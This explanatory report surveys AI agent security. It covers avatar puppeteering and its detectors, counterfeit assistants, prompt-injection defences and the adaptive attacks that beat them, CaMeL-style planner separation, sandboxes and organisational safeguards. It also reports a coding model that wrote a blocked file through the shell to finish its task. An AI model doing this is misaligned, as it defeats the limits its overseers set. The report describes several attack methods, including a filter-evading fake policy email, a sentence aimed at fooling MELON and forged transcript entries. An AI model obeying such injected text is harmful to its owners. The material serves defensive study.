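Suppose Alice and Bob are talking in a world that an attacker built. The attacker's script mutes Alice for Bob and lets him hear the attacker. If the attacker uses a clone of Alice's voice, Bob believes she is still speaking, while Alice doesn't know that he can't hear her. In Roblox, the script can also show a false "speaking" icon beside her name.

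An attacker has to follow the conversation and speak at the right moments, so the attack is hard to carry out on many people at once. It also worked on only two of the five platforms the researchers tested, VRChat and Roblox, because Horizon Worlds, Spatial and Frame don't let a world's builder change other users' audio in this way. VRChat and Roblox could also prevent builders from doing this, although builders might lose some legitimate sound effects.

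Platforms review new worlds mainly for content such as violence or sexual material. Nobody intervened against the researchers' worlds, though Mengascini and colleagues acknowledge that platforms may run checks that outsiders can't see. For several older attacks, Roblox's built-in AI coding assistant wrote the scripts from a short prompt.

They tested with their own accounts and did not measure how many people the voice attack would deceive. *Illusion Worlds* (2025) provides some evidence from related tricks in social VR. Of 30 participants, 83.3% missed a fake button, and none noticed a transparent object that intercepted their input. None could tell malicious QR codes from harmless ones, but people can't do that by eye outside VR either, so this result is weak evidence about VR itself.

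### Driving someone else's face

A talking-head generator animates a portrait with the movements of a person on camera. Some video-call systems use one to save bandwidth. At the start of a call, Anna's computer sends her portrait. After that, it sends only a short list of numbers for each frame, describing her expression and head position. A generator on the receiver's computer uses these numbers to redraw her face.

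Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Puppeteers*, write the picture that the receiver sees as:

*g*(*f*(*V*), *R*)

Here *V* is the frame from the camera, *f* turns it into the list of numbers, *R* is the portrait and *g* is the generator. In an honest call, *V* and *R* both come from Anna. In an attack called puppeteering, the attacker, Ben, sends Anna's portrait as *R* and uses his own camera for *V*. The receiver then sees Anna smile whenever Ben smiles.

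Ordinary deepfake detectors look for signs that software generated a video. NVIDIA sells one that scores each frame for such signs, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia brings synthetic video detection to enterprise AI platform*. These detectors may help when a video is supposed to come straight from a camera, but they don't identify who is driving a legitimate avatar. They can't tell Ben's call from Anna's because the same software generates both.

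Vahdati and colleagues tested seven deepfake detectors on puppeteered videos and found AUCs from 0.50 to 0.68. AUC, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, is the chance that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random honest video. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

The team's own method examines the numbers sent during the call, which retain traces of the sender's anatomy, such as the distance between the eyes. Comparing these numbers directly with the portrait doesn't work well, because two people with their heads at the same angle often produce more similar numbers than one person with two expressions. The team therefore trained a network to group examples of the same person in different poses and separate examples of different people in the same pose.

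Across 15 combinations of dataset and generator, this method had an average AUC of 0.97. The AUC fell to 0.925 when the researchers trained the method on 46 people from one dataset and tested it on two other datasets. The method needs about 40 frames, or 1.3 seconds of video, to work well. It becomes less reliable when the speaker turns far to one side, covers part of the face, moves quickly or sits in poor light. An attacker could create most of these conditions deliberately and blame a bad camera.

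Even a detector with a high AUC can raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company holds 10,000 calls, of which ten are puppeteered, and a detector catches nine of those but also flags 5% of the honest calls, or about 500. A warning would then be a good reason to check the caller's identity in another way, but not enough to accuse anyone.

### Recognising the driver by movement

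Avatar fingerprinting compares the movements in a video with those of the person allowed to use the avatar. *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* (Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task. People have habits, such as raising one eyebrow more than the other, and a good generator copies these onto whatever face it draws. The researchers tracked points on the face and trained a network to group videos by who was controlling the avatar, regardless of whose face it showed.

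"Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos" presents a method for verifying who is controlling an avatar's face. Its dataset, NVFAIR, contains more than 650,000 synthetic videos of 161 people. In some videos a person's movements animate their own face, and in others they animate someone else's. The method had an average AUC of 0.85, and 0.83 on videos from generators it had not been trained on.

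Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*, work directly from the video instead of tracked points. A network turns each frame into a set of features, *f*ₜ. These contain a nearly constant part for the avatar's appearance, *a*, and a changing part for the driver's movement, *m*ₜ. Subtracting one frame's features from the next removes the appearance:

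(*a* + *m*ₜ₊₁) − (*a* + *m*ₜ) = *m*ₜ₊₁ − *m*ₜ

Only the change in movement is left, so the network can't rely on recognising the face. This version reached an AUC of 0.877 on NVFAIR.

These results depend heavily on test conditions being similar to those in training. For *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting*, Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues (2026) made 66,069 videos of 109 people with three newer generators. The table shows how their combined system performed after training on one generator (LivePortrait) and one set of recordings (CREMA-D).

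| Test videos | AUC |
|---|---|
| Same generator and recordings, but new people | 95.2% |
| Different generator (HunyuanPortrait) | 79.3% |
| Different generator (GAGAvatar) | 78.4% |
| Same generator, different recordings (RAVDESS) | 67.5% |

LivePortrait was a bad case. Systems trained on other generators often lost less, and training on all three generators also reduced the losses. But a company can't choose which generator an attacker uses, so the first row doesn't reliably predict performance in real calls.

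The results also varied by age group. For one system and generator, the AUC was about 89% for younger adults but 69.6% for those aged 46 to 60. Another system, tested on a different generator, did better with the older group than with the younger ones. The test included few older people, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but an organisation would need to check for age differences before relying on such a system.

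Generators may also learn to copy the habits that fingerprinting depends on. *Avatar V* (2026) describes a system from the avatar company HeyGen that reproduces a person's talking rhythm, usual expressions and gestures from a short video. If an attacker could give a false Anna the real Anna's mannerisms, a fingerprint check might accept the fake. HeyGen requires people to confirm their consent before it makes custom avatars of them, but this safeguard doesn't apply to someone running a freely available generator at home.

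*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) extends the idea to cloned voices, by trying to identify the person whose speech drives the clone.

### The privacy cost

A system that recognises Anna by her movements can also recognise her when she wants to stay anonymous. Many people use an avatar so that strangers won't know who they are. Chapariniya and colleagues review several studies that identified people from facial movement alone, after removing their appearance.

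Besides identifying a person, recordings of head and body motion can expose their age, gender, ethnicity, emotions and health conditions, according to research reviewed by Yang and colleagues. World builders could read avatars' positions on all five platforms that Mengascini and colleagues tested, so a stranger who builds a popular world might collect such recordings without installing anything.

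Avatar fingerprinting usually requires a stored profile of each authorised user. If someone steals the profile, the user can't change how they smile as they would change a password. Vahdati and colleagues avoid the need for a stored profile by comparing the sender with the portrait from the same call, but their results also show how much information about the sender's face is in data meant only to describe movement.

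The check seems easier to justify for a bank call, where customers must identify themselves anyway and can agree to it, than for every conversation in a virtual world. Organisations could reduce the burden by keeping profiles only for staff who approve large payments.

### Liveness checks and the US$25 million call

The best-known fraud of this kind involved an ordinary deepfake. CNN reported in February 2024 that a finance worker had paid US$25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Papers from 2026 still cite the case as their main example. Research on puppeteered avatars has advanced faster than public reporting of such crimes, and there is little basis for estimating their current cost.

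Banks and other services often try to detect a false face with a liveness check, in which they ask the person to turn their head, smile or cover part of their face. A recording can't respond to random requests, but a live attacker can, because face-swap software places the victim's face over the attacker's own as it moves. Unusual movements may still produce visible flaws in the false face.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this in 108 sessions with six volunteers and two face-swap tools. A detector's AUC was 0.878 when the volunteers held still and 0.988 when they made random gestures. The complete system missed two of 72 attacks but rejected four of 36 genuine sessions, a rate that would inconvenience many customers at a bank.

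Covering part of the face, one of the gestures tested, made the tool FaceFusion harder to detect than holding still, with the AUC falling from 0.910 to 0.840. FaceFusion was running with a setting that keeps hands visible in front of the false face. This may explain the result, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with the setting off. They recommend testing the gestures again as attack tools change.

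Genuine users also responded faster, taking a median of 3.1 seconds to satisfy the system, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two tools. This difference is useful but small, and a slow computer or connection could delay a genuine user by as much.

Commercial checks can be much weaker. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) used false camera feeds, deepfakes and video-game characters to test companies that verify ages for adult websites in Europe. No company's system withstood every attack. One system asked users to turn their heads but still accepted false faces. Two others flashed random colours at the user, which stopped the researchers from reusing recorded videos in one type of attack.

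Liveness checks of this kind are also poorly suited to calls that allow avatars. They are designed to detect flaws in a synthetic face, but Anna's legitimate avatar may have the same flaws when she drives it herself.

### Signed video and a second channel

Media provenance is a record of where a picture, recording or video came from. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes Content Credentials, a provenance standard that uses cryptography to attach a record of a file's origin and edits to the file. A company could sign its public announcements this way so that viewers can check whether a video came from the company and whether anyone has changed it since.

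However, a valid record wouldn't expose Ben if he used the company's own avatar software to animate Anna's face, because the software could correctly sign the video as its own output. The record would also have to show who had logged in to drive the avatar, and even that wouldn't expose Ben if he used a stolen login. A missing record proves little as long as many legitimate videos don't have one.

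Calling the person back over a second channel is a way to check a request without having to judge whether a face is real. If the finance worker had ended the video call and telephoned the chief financial officer on a number already in the company's records, the real officer could have denied making the request. Calling back would also work against a hijacked headset, unless the attacker also controls the phone. The method takes little technology, but staff need permission to delay an urgent order from someone who appears to be their boss.

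The second channel must be one that the attacker didn't supply. *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026) examines systems in which people confirm a contact's identity through social media accounts. An attacker with fake accounts can fool users however careful they are, because all the details they check agree with one another. A phone number given during a suspicious call has the same weakness.

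Reading a short code aloud isn't a reliable substitute either. The same paper reviews earlier experiments by Shirvanian and Saxena in which attackers succeeded in 30% to 40% of attempts because people compared the codes too hastily.

*CallShield* (2026) automates the check within a phone call. The two phones share a secret in advance. One sends a fresh random number, and the other combines it with the secret and hides the answer in the sound of the call. The 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an answer recorded from an earlier call will almost certainly be wrong. A caller who has cloned a voice but doesn't have the secret fails the check. The scheme can't help with a first call from a stranger, and malware that can use the secret on the caller's phone could pass the check.

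### Counterfeit assistants

A criminal can fake an AI assistant by copying its name and logo onto a download page, an app or a browser extension. The victim then willingly installs the malware, and may not be suspicious when it asks for passwords, model keys and permission to read mail, because a real assistant asks for these too.

OpenClaw's name changes made it easier to impersonate. The project dropped the name Clawdbot after a conflict over its similarity to Anthropic's Claude, and criminals then ran campaigns impersonating it under its next name, Moltbot, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. Old guides and links still use the previous name after a change, so newcomers can't easily tell which website belongs to the project.

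ThaiCERT based its notice on a post by the antivirus company Malwarebytes. The notice is evidence that the campaigns took place, but it doesn't show how many people they deceived, what the impostors distributed or how much malware they delivered.

A fake "AI helper" browser extension could also simulate clicks in a real assistant in the same browser, as in Manifold Security's attack on Claude for Chrome. The person who installed the extension might then lose control of the real assistant.

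App stores and extension marketplaces can verify publishers and display their names. This makes it harder to pose as Anthropic or OpenAI, if users check the name and know what it should be. It helps less with a new open-source project whose publisher few people recognise. Even a familiar name doesn't guarantee safe contents, as the tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace showed.

Users can avoid many imitations by going to the developer's known website instead of following an advertisement or a link in a message. A project that changes its name can help by keeping its old web addresses and social media accounts and directing visitors to the new ones. Otherwise, an impostor may be able to register the old ones and attract people who still search for the old name.

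## Which technical defences stop a hijacking or limit its damage?

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, warn it about them in the prompt, or filter them out before it reads them. These defences block most known attacks, but when researchers wrote new attacks designed to beat twelve published defences, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Other defences limit the damage when a model obeys an attacker. They restrict what the agent can do, usually including what it can do for its owner.

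### Prompts, training and filters

The easiest defence is to change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the outside text. In adversarial training, developers show a model many attacks and adjust it until it ignores them. A filter is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack.

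MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the owner's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text, so MELON blocks it.

Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of the defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps rewriting the text to get around a particular defence. In one method, a language model proposed variations of an attack, and a program kept the most promising ones and varied them again.

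Spotlighting and sandwiching had held the success rate of known attacks to as little as 1%, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON failed 76% of the time against attackers who didn't know how it worked and 95% against those who did. The informed attackers added a sentence telling the model to ignore their instructions if it was only summarising.

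One text that got past a filter described a supposed company policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A reader who doesn't know the company would see no sign of an attack, and a filter strict enough to block this text would also block ordinary office mail.

Nasr and colleagues had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests their program received the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant doesn't get that feedback. But the more than 500 people who entered the team's contest together broke every defence in a selected set of scenarios, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them. The team still considers filters useful against unskilled attackers, because filters are easy to add.

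*AutoPI* (2026) cites a similar result for eight defences built for agents. Attackers who had access to the models' internals got past each defence more than half the time.

### Training on near-duplicates

To collect attacks for adversarial training, developers often train a second model to write injections and reward it when the agent obeys one. They then train the agent on all the successful attacks.

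Training an agent on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it safer. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent in 69% of tasks and yielded 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and yielded 4,282. They trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. The most effective of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of tests and the other copy in 27.5%.

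This is probably because many of the collected attacks were near-duplicates. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its owner's task is already finished, it gets the same reward for repeating the trick as for finding a new one. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such copies may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

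To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the trick behind each attack. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the tricks collected so far explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds.

Training on the larger collection left the agent easier to hijack than training on the smaller one, but that doesn't mean training was worse than no training. The gap of 20 percentage points also comes from only 40 tasks, of which 19 were hijacked with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them.

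He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another training method and another model. PISmith's collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but the gap was only one or two tasks in all but the first. This is good evidence that the number of collected attacks is a poor indicator of an agent's safety, but weak evidence that extra attacks do harm.

Results from the researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, suggest that the variety of attacks used in training matters more than their number. PIPETTE gives the attacking model an extra reward for a trick it hasn't used before. Its collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks, and the most effective new method hijacked the agent trained on that collection in only 20% of tests.

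Training can also make an agent less useful. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to copy examples of safe behaviour, it completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. He et al. suspect that such agents learn to give up whenever they read something that sounds like a command. The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves its owner's request, and it avoided this loss.

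The table shows the results of He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B. The last column comes from Nasr and colleagues' retest, which used other models, so the two sets of attack rates are not directly comparable. CaMeL, explained below, separates instructions from data.

| Defence | Known attacks that succeeded | Owner's tasks completed under attack | Owner's tasks completed without an attack | Success of adaptive attacks in the retest |
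|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% | – |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% | Above 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% | Above 90% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% | 71% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% | 76% to 95% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% | Not tested |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% | Not tested |

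The filters have little effect on an agent's work until an attack arrives, but then they discard the whole email or web page, including information the agent needs for its task. A stranger who only wants to stop an assistant from working could therefore trigger the filters on purpose.

PIPETTE has the best results in the table, but its inventors ran the comparison. They also tried adaptive attacks on three models trained with PIPETTE, and these attacks succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks after about 250 attempts each. But a small model wrote the attacks, with no instructions about how PIPETTE works. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had looked just as good before a stronger attacker tried them.

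### Can training ever solve the problem?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that training, markers and filters can stop a hijacking. He thinks they only imitate the protection a database gets from separating instructions from data, and that an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways.

The retest fits this argument but doesn't prove it, since a better training method could still appear. A low attack success rate can't disprove it either, because it covers only the attacks tried. David C advises developers to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and not to use a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk.

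He also recommends that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can send the owner an email but can't open her files, so her assistant shouldn't be able to open them while reading the stranger's email.

### Separating instructions from data

Applied strictly, this rule would prevent many useful tasks, such as finding a price in a stranger's email and saving it in a private spreadsheet. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is meant to allow such tasks. It uses two language models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023.

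*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which one model, the planner, receives the owner's request but no outside content. The planner writes a short program that determines which tools to use and in what order, and the harness runs it. If a step requires information from an email, the harness gives the email to a second model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address. The planner never receives the email, so instructions hidden there can't change the plan.

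Attackers can still change the values a plan uses. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the plan is to read the messages in a chat channel, find Bob's email address in them, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. A stranger in the channel can't add another step, but can post their own address as Bob's and receive the message.

CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and with who may see it. A rule written in ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. A rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted text would stop the stranger's attack. It would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from untrusted text too. The owner would have to approve the address or choose Bob from her contacts.

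*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on AgentDojo tasks divided among several cooperating agents. Known attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks even without CaMeL, so most of the improvement came from weaker models. For GPT-4.1, the success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

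On another set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planner has to write its program before it sees what the tools return, and stronger models seem to be better at this. But no planner can write out the steps in advance for a request such as "do what the plumber's email asks", because the steps are in the email.

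All the attacks that still worked exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a coordinating agent pasted a summary of database records into its instructions for a notification agent. The records contained a planted instruction. The notification agent's planner treated it as part of the task, and the agent emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. No attack succeeded against it, but scores fell by another 3.2 points on average.

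Peters-Gill and colleagues used only known attacks, and one member of their team, Ilia Shumailov, helped create CaMeL. Shumailov and several of CaMeL's other creators also worked on the 2025 retest, which didn't include CaMeL. A separate team, He and colleagues, measured the 1.7% rate, also using known attacks. The case for CaMeL rests more on its design, which keeps strangers' text away from the planner, than on these rates.

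*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds gaps in the design's formal guarantees. For example, an attacker who can tell whether a rule blocked an action may learn something about the secret data the rule was protecting. The paper makes the same criticism of a related system, FIDES.

A rule can also stop a task after the agent has already changed something. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, reduces this problem by checking the plan before it runs. If a company requires approval before its agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only at the moment of disconnection. CaMeLoT would reject the plan at the start and give the planner feedback on what to correct. It has to simplify loops in the plan to check them, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

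Separation is harder for agents that operate a screen, because the planner has to anticipate what the screen might show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program with about 40 branches for different situations, ten times as many as in a typical AgentDojo plan. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without separation.

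An attacker can't add a branch to such a program but can lead the agent into an existing one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's plan included dealing with cookie notices, so it clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. A rule about clicking would hardly help, because a click can close a window or confirm a payment.

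### Sandboxing and least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. For example, a weather skill doesn't need to read email. A sandbox can enforce such limits from outside the model, even when an attack on the model has succeeded.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested how well existing assistants do this. They tried 16 attacks, delivered as chat messages or malicious skills, on OpenClaw and three similar agents, mostly with the recommended settings. The three others were IronClaw, which puts security first, Nanobot, which has a deliberately small code base, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

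None of the four agents withstood every attack, and OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, withstood none. Sandboxes protected files and keys well where they covered everything the agent could do, but small gaps could defeat them. The researchers could still change IronClaw's configuration and read NemoClaw's standing instructions. All four let one chat user obtain another's data and could send messages to outsiders.

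Some of these results reflect how people use the agents more than broken protections. The attacks between users, for example, tested a protection that OpenClaw doesn't claim to offer. The results also depended on the model. The main tests used a Qwen model that readily obeyed. When Pirch and colleagues switched OpenClaw to GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked with their original wording. The researchers didn't try to adapt the attacks to that model, so five is a minimum.

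Restrictions also remove features. Several attacks failed against IronClaw partly because it lacks the functions they needed. A list of permitted websites limits where a hijacked agent can send stolen data, but it also stops the agent from looking things up elsewhere. Email and chat need similar limits, or the attacker will send the data through them instead.

A sandbox can't protect what the agent needs inside it. A mail assistant needs access to the mailbox, so a hijacker who controls the assistant can still read the mail. The owner can reduce the loss by giving the assistant access only to the folder or dates that the task requires.

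Limits on individual tools are weaker than a sandbox around the whole agent. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with the model GPT-6.1 Sol. With approvals turned off, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but the model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. The model did this to finish its task, with no attacker involved. Codex's default mode avoids this problem because the operating system applies the limit to shell commands too.

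### Protecting settings and memory

If a hijacker can change an agent's settings or memory, the attack can outlast the session. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents could edit their own settings files when approvals were off. Notes an agent saved to memory also returned as input in the next session, and deleting a note left a copy in the earlier session's transcript. When the researchers added a forged entry to a saved transcript and resumed the session, all three agents passed the entry to the model as a message from the user.

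An owner can make settings, hooks and instruction files read-only for the agent. NemoClaw does this by building its configuration into the sealed system the agent runs in. This would have kept AgentWorm out of AGENTS.md. It would do less against the Shai-Hulud worms, which run as ordinary malware under the owner's account and may be able to remove the protection. The owner also has to make every change to these files personally, even though many people choose assistants like OpenClaw for their ability to improve themselves.

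Memory is harder to protect, since the agent has to write to it. Li and colleagues suggest recording where each note came from, limiting it to the task it belongs to and reviewing it before later sessions use it. For instance, if the agent writes a note after reading a stranger's email, the harness could hold that note back until the owner has seen it. Li and colleagues did not test how many attacks such rules would stop. A record of the source also wouldn't help much if the harness then gave the model every note as ordinary text.

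### Asking before risky actions

Asking the owner for confirmation can stop a hijacked agent just before it acts, unless the owner has got used to approving requests without reading them. Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious skills can exploit this habit. Confirmation requests therefore work best when they are rare, for example before a payment, a permanent deletion or a message to a new recipient. The harness should write the request and show the actual recipient and attachments, because a deceived model might describe the theft of a contract as "sending the requested file".

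Codex and Claude Code can also use a second model to approve or block actions. Li and colleagues tested what happens when this model fails, for example by returning an error or no answer. Both products retried for one to three minutes, then blocked the action every time. When the second model worked normally, it allowed 44 of 45 harmless actions.

These tests didn't include attempts to deceive the approving model. That model reads the proposed action and, in Codex, also the agent's reasons and tool output, so an injection that fooled the agent may reach it too. It works much like the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated, and owners shouldn't rely on it alone for actions they can't undo.

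### Are these old attacks in a new place?

Like Pirch and colleagues, Li and colleagues compare agents with operating systems, which have had to contain untrusted programs for decades. Li and colleagues looked for agent equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. They found that 65 were missing entirely, most of them protections, and only 11 worked in essentially the same way. They argue that several well-known attacks on agents are old attacks that exploit the lack of one of these mechanisms. For example, memory poisoning is tampering with an unprotected store, and running up someone's model bill is an overload attack on a system without quotas.

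The exact numbers deserve some caution. Li and colleagues judged 84 of the 116 mechanisms by analysing documents and designs. When they tested 25 mechanisms, two of their verdicts changed. The count also gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing barrier between privileges.

The comparison works well for what happens after a model has been fooled. In the AgentCorruption attack on Amazon's platform, one role gave access to every agent in a region, a mistake that an administrator in the 1980s would have recognised. Sandboxes, quotas and narrow permissions already exist and need little new research.

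Li and colleagues list five problems for which they found no ready remedy in operating systems:

- The agent writes the log that investigators would use to check it.
- A resumed session trusts whatever is in the saved file.
- The agent has no clock that it can trust.
- Error messages are ordinary text, so they can contain instructions.
- Tokens, here the units of text that a model processes, cost money as well as computing power.

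Some of these problems seem less new than the list suggests. Ordinary programs often write their own logs, and victims of stolen cloud accounts also receive a bill. The clock problem is real but narrow. All three coding agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, which could make an expired certificate look valid. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs, because the model checked the computer's clock. A harness that supplied the time would probably solve most of the clock problem.

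Li and colleagues left the model out of their comparison, so the list omits the largest difference. Modern processors can mark part of the memory as data, so that the computer never runs anything stored there as a program. Pirch and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable equivalent for the text that a language model reads. CaMeL works around this problem by keeping outside text away from the planner.

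Operating systems also can't evaluate what text means. The money-radar skill steered people towards products that earned its publisher money, and no file permission could have detected the bias in its advice. The closest older attack is phishing, which deceives the person at the computer. Operating systems never solved phishing, but they can limit how much a deceived user can destroy.

### One malicious email under three designs

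Suppose an owner asks her mail assistant to find the plumber's quote in today's mail and send the price to her partner, Tom. Another of today's emails, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to forward her latest bank statement to an outside address, now and every month. Assume that any model that reads the instruction obeys it.

In the simplest design, one model reads everything and has the owner's full access. The model has had adversarial training and a filter checks its mail, but neither defence has worked against this email.

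The second design uses the same model in a sandbox. For this task, the harness lets it read only today's mail and send messages only to the owner's contacts. The assistant can't change its settings or memory, and the harness requires the owner's approval before the assistant sends an attachment.

The third design separates the planner from the reader. The planner writes a program that selects today's message from the plumber's address, has the reader extract a number from it, and sends that number to the address listed for Tom in the contacts.

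| What the attacker can reach | One model with full access | Sandbox and narrow permissions | Separate planner and reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | The whole mailbox | Today's mail | None |
| Files and keys on the computer | Everything the owner's account can open | None | None |
| Recipients | Anyone | The owner's contacts | None of the attacker's choosing |
| Later sessions | Settings and memory | None | None |
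| What the owner and Tom read | Anything | Anything | A false price, if the attacker can pose as the plumber |
| What the owner gives up | Nothing | Older mail, new recipients and new memories during this task | Tasks whose steps depend on what an email says |

With full access, the assistant sends the bank statement and can schedule it to go out again every month. In the sandbox, it can't reach the statement unless the bank sent it today, and it can't write to the outside address. The stranger could still make it send Tom a wrong price or copy another of today's emails into its message to him.

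With a separate planner, the reader never receives the stranger's email. If the attacker forges the plumber's address, the worst result is a wrong number, because the reader can return only a number. If the plan let it return a whole paragraph and Tom also used an assistant, the hidden instruction could reach that assistant.

A harness could use different designs for different requests. It could use the planner and reader for routine requests like this one. For a request such as "do what the plumber asks", it could switch to the sandbox with narrow permissions and ask the owner before doing anything irreversible. None of the three designs would help if an infostealer on her computer copied the token for her mailbox, because the thief could then read the mail without using the assistant.

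## What should organisations do before and after an agent is compromised?

CAISI pointed out that contestants hijacked every model in Gray Swan's competition, so an organisation that runs agents should plan for one of them being hijacked. The damage will depend largely on earlier preparation, such as finding out which agents exist and deciding who may switch them off. Government agencies mostly agree on what this preparation involves, but nearly all their advice is voluntary, and very little of it covers who should pay for the damage.

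### Knowing which agents exist

Saul (2026), who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents, advises organisations to start by cataloguing the identities their software uses, including roles, keys and the tokens that let one program act for another. A list of agents alone would not have revealed the shared role behind the AgentCorruption attack.

Each agent also needs a named owner who knows what it is for and can agree to shut it down. Otherwise, an agent may keep running with a working key after its project ends. In its *Agentic AI addendum*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that agents can leave access open if nobody decommissions them properly.

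In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are actually running, and denying access to any unregistered agent or key. This would lock out a forgotten or fake agent. It wouldn't catch an employee who installs OpenClaw on a laptop and gives it their own password, because the company's systems would identify the agent as the employee.

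### Separate identities, approved tools and logs

In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, Fisher and Galluzzo describe this password sharing as a common pattern but give no figure. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it.

Suppose an accountant's agent logs in as the accountant and someone hijacks it. If the agent makes a payment, the log attributes it to the accountant, and the company can't cut off the agent without locking out the accountant too. If the agent has its own account, the company can see which of the two acted and suspend only the agent.

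Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't by itself reveal a hijacking. In an example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an attacker controls a purchasing agent through one of its tools, and the log looks normal, which delays discovery.

To protect agents' tokens, NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that requires a program to prove it holds a particular private key whenever it uses its token. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, but the infostealer in the February OpenClaw case also took a private key.

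Companies have much less control over their customers' agents because they can't issue identities to those agents. Fisher and Galluzzo report that the standards body FIDO is looking at ways to link an agent's credentials to its user's, but this work is at an early stage.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that organisations guard against poisoned packages and skills by keeping a list of approved tools and versions and checking it regularly. Such a list would not have stopped the money-radar skill, because its advice came from the publisher's server. The agencies also want tool descriptions to follow a standard format without persuasive language. Qiao and colleagues' test with flattering agent cards supports this recommendation.

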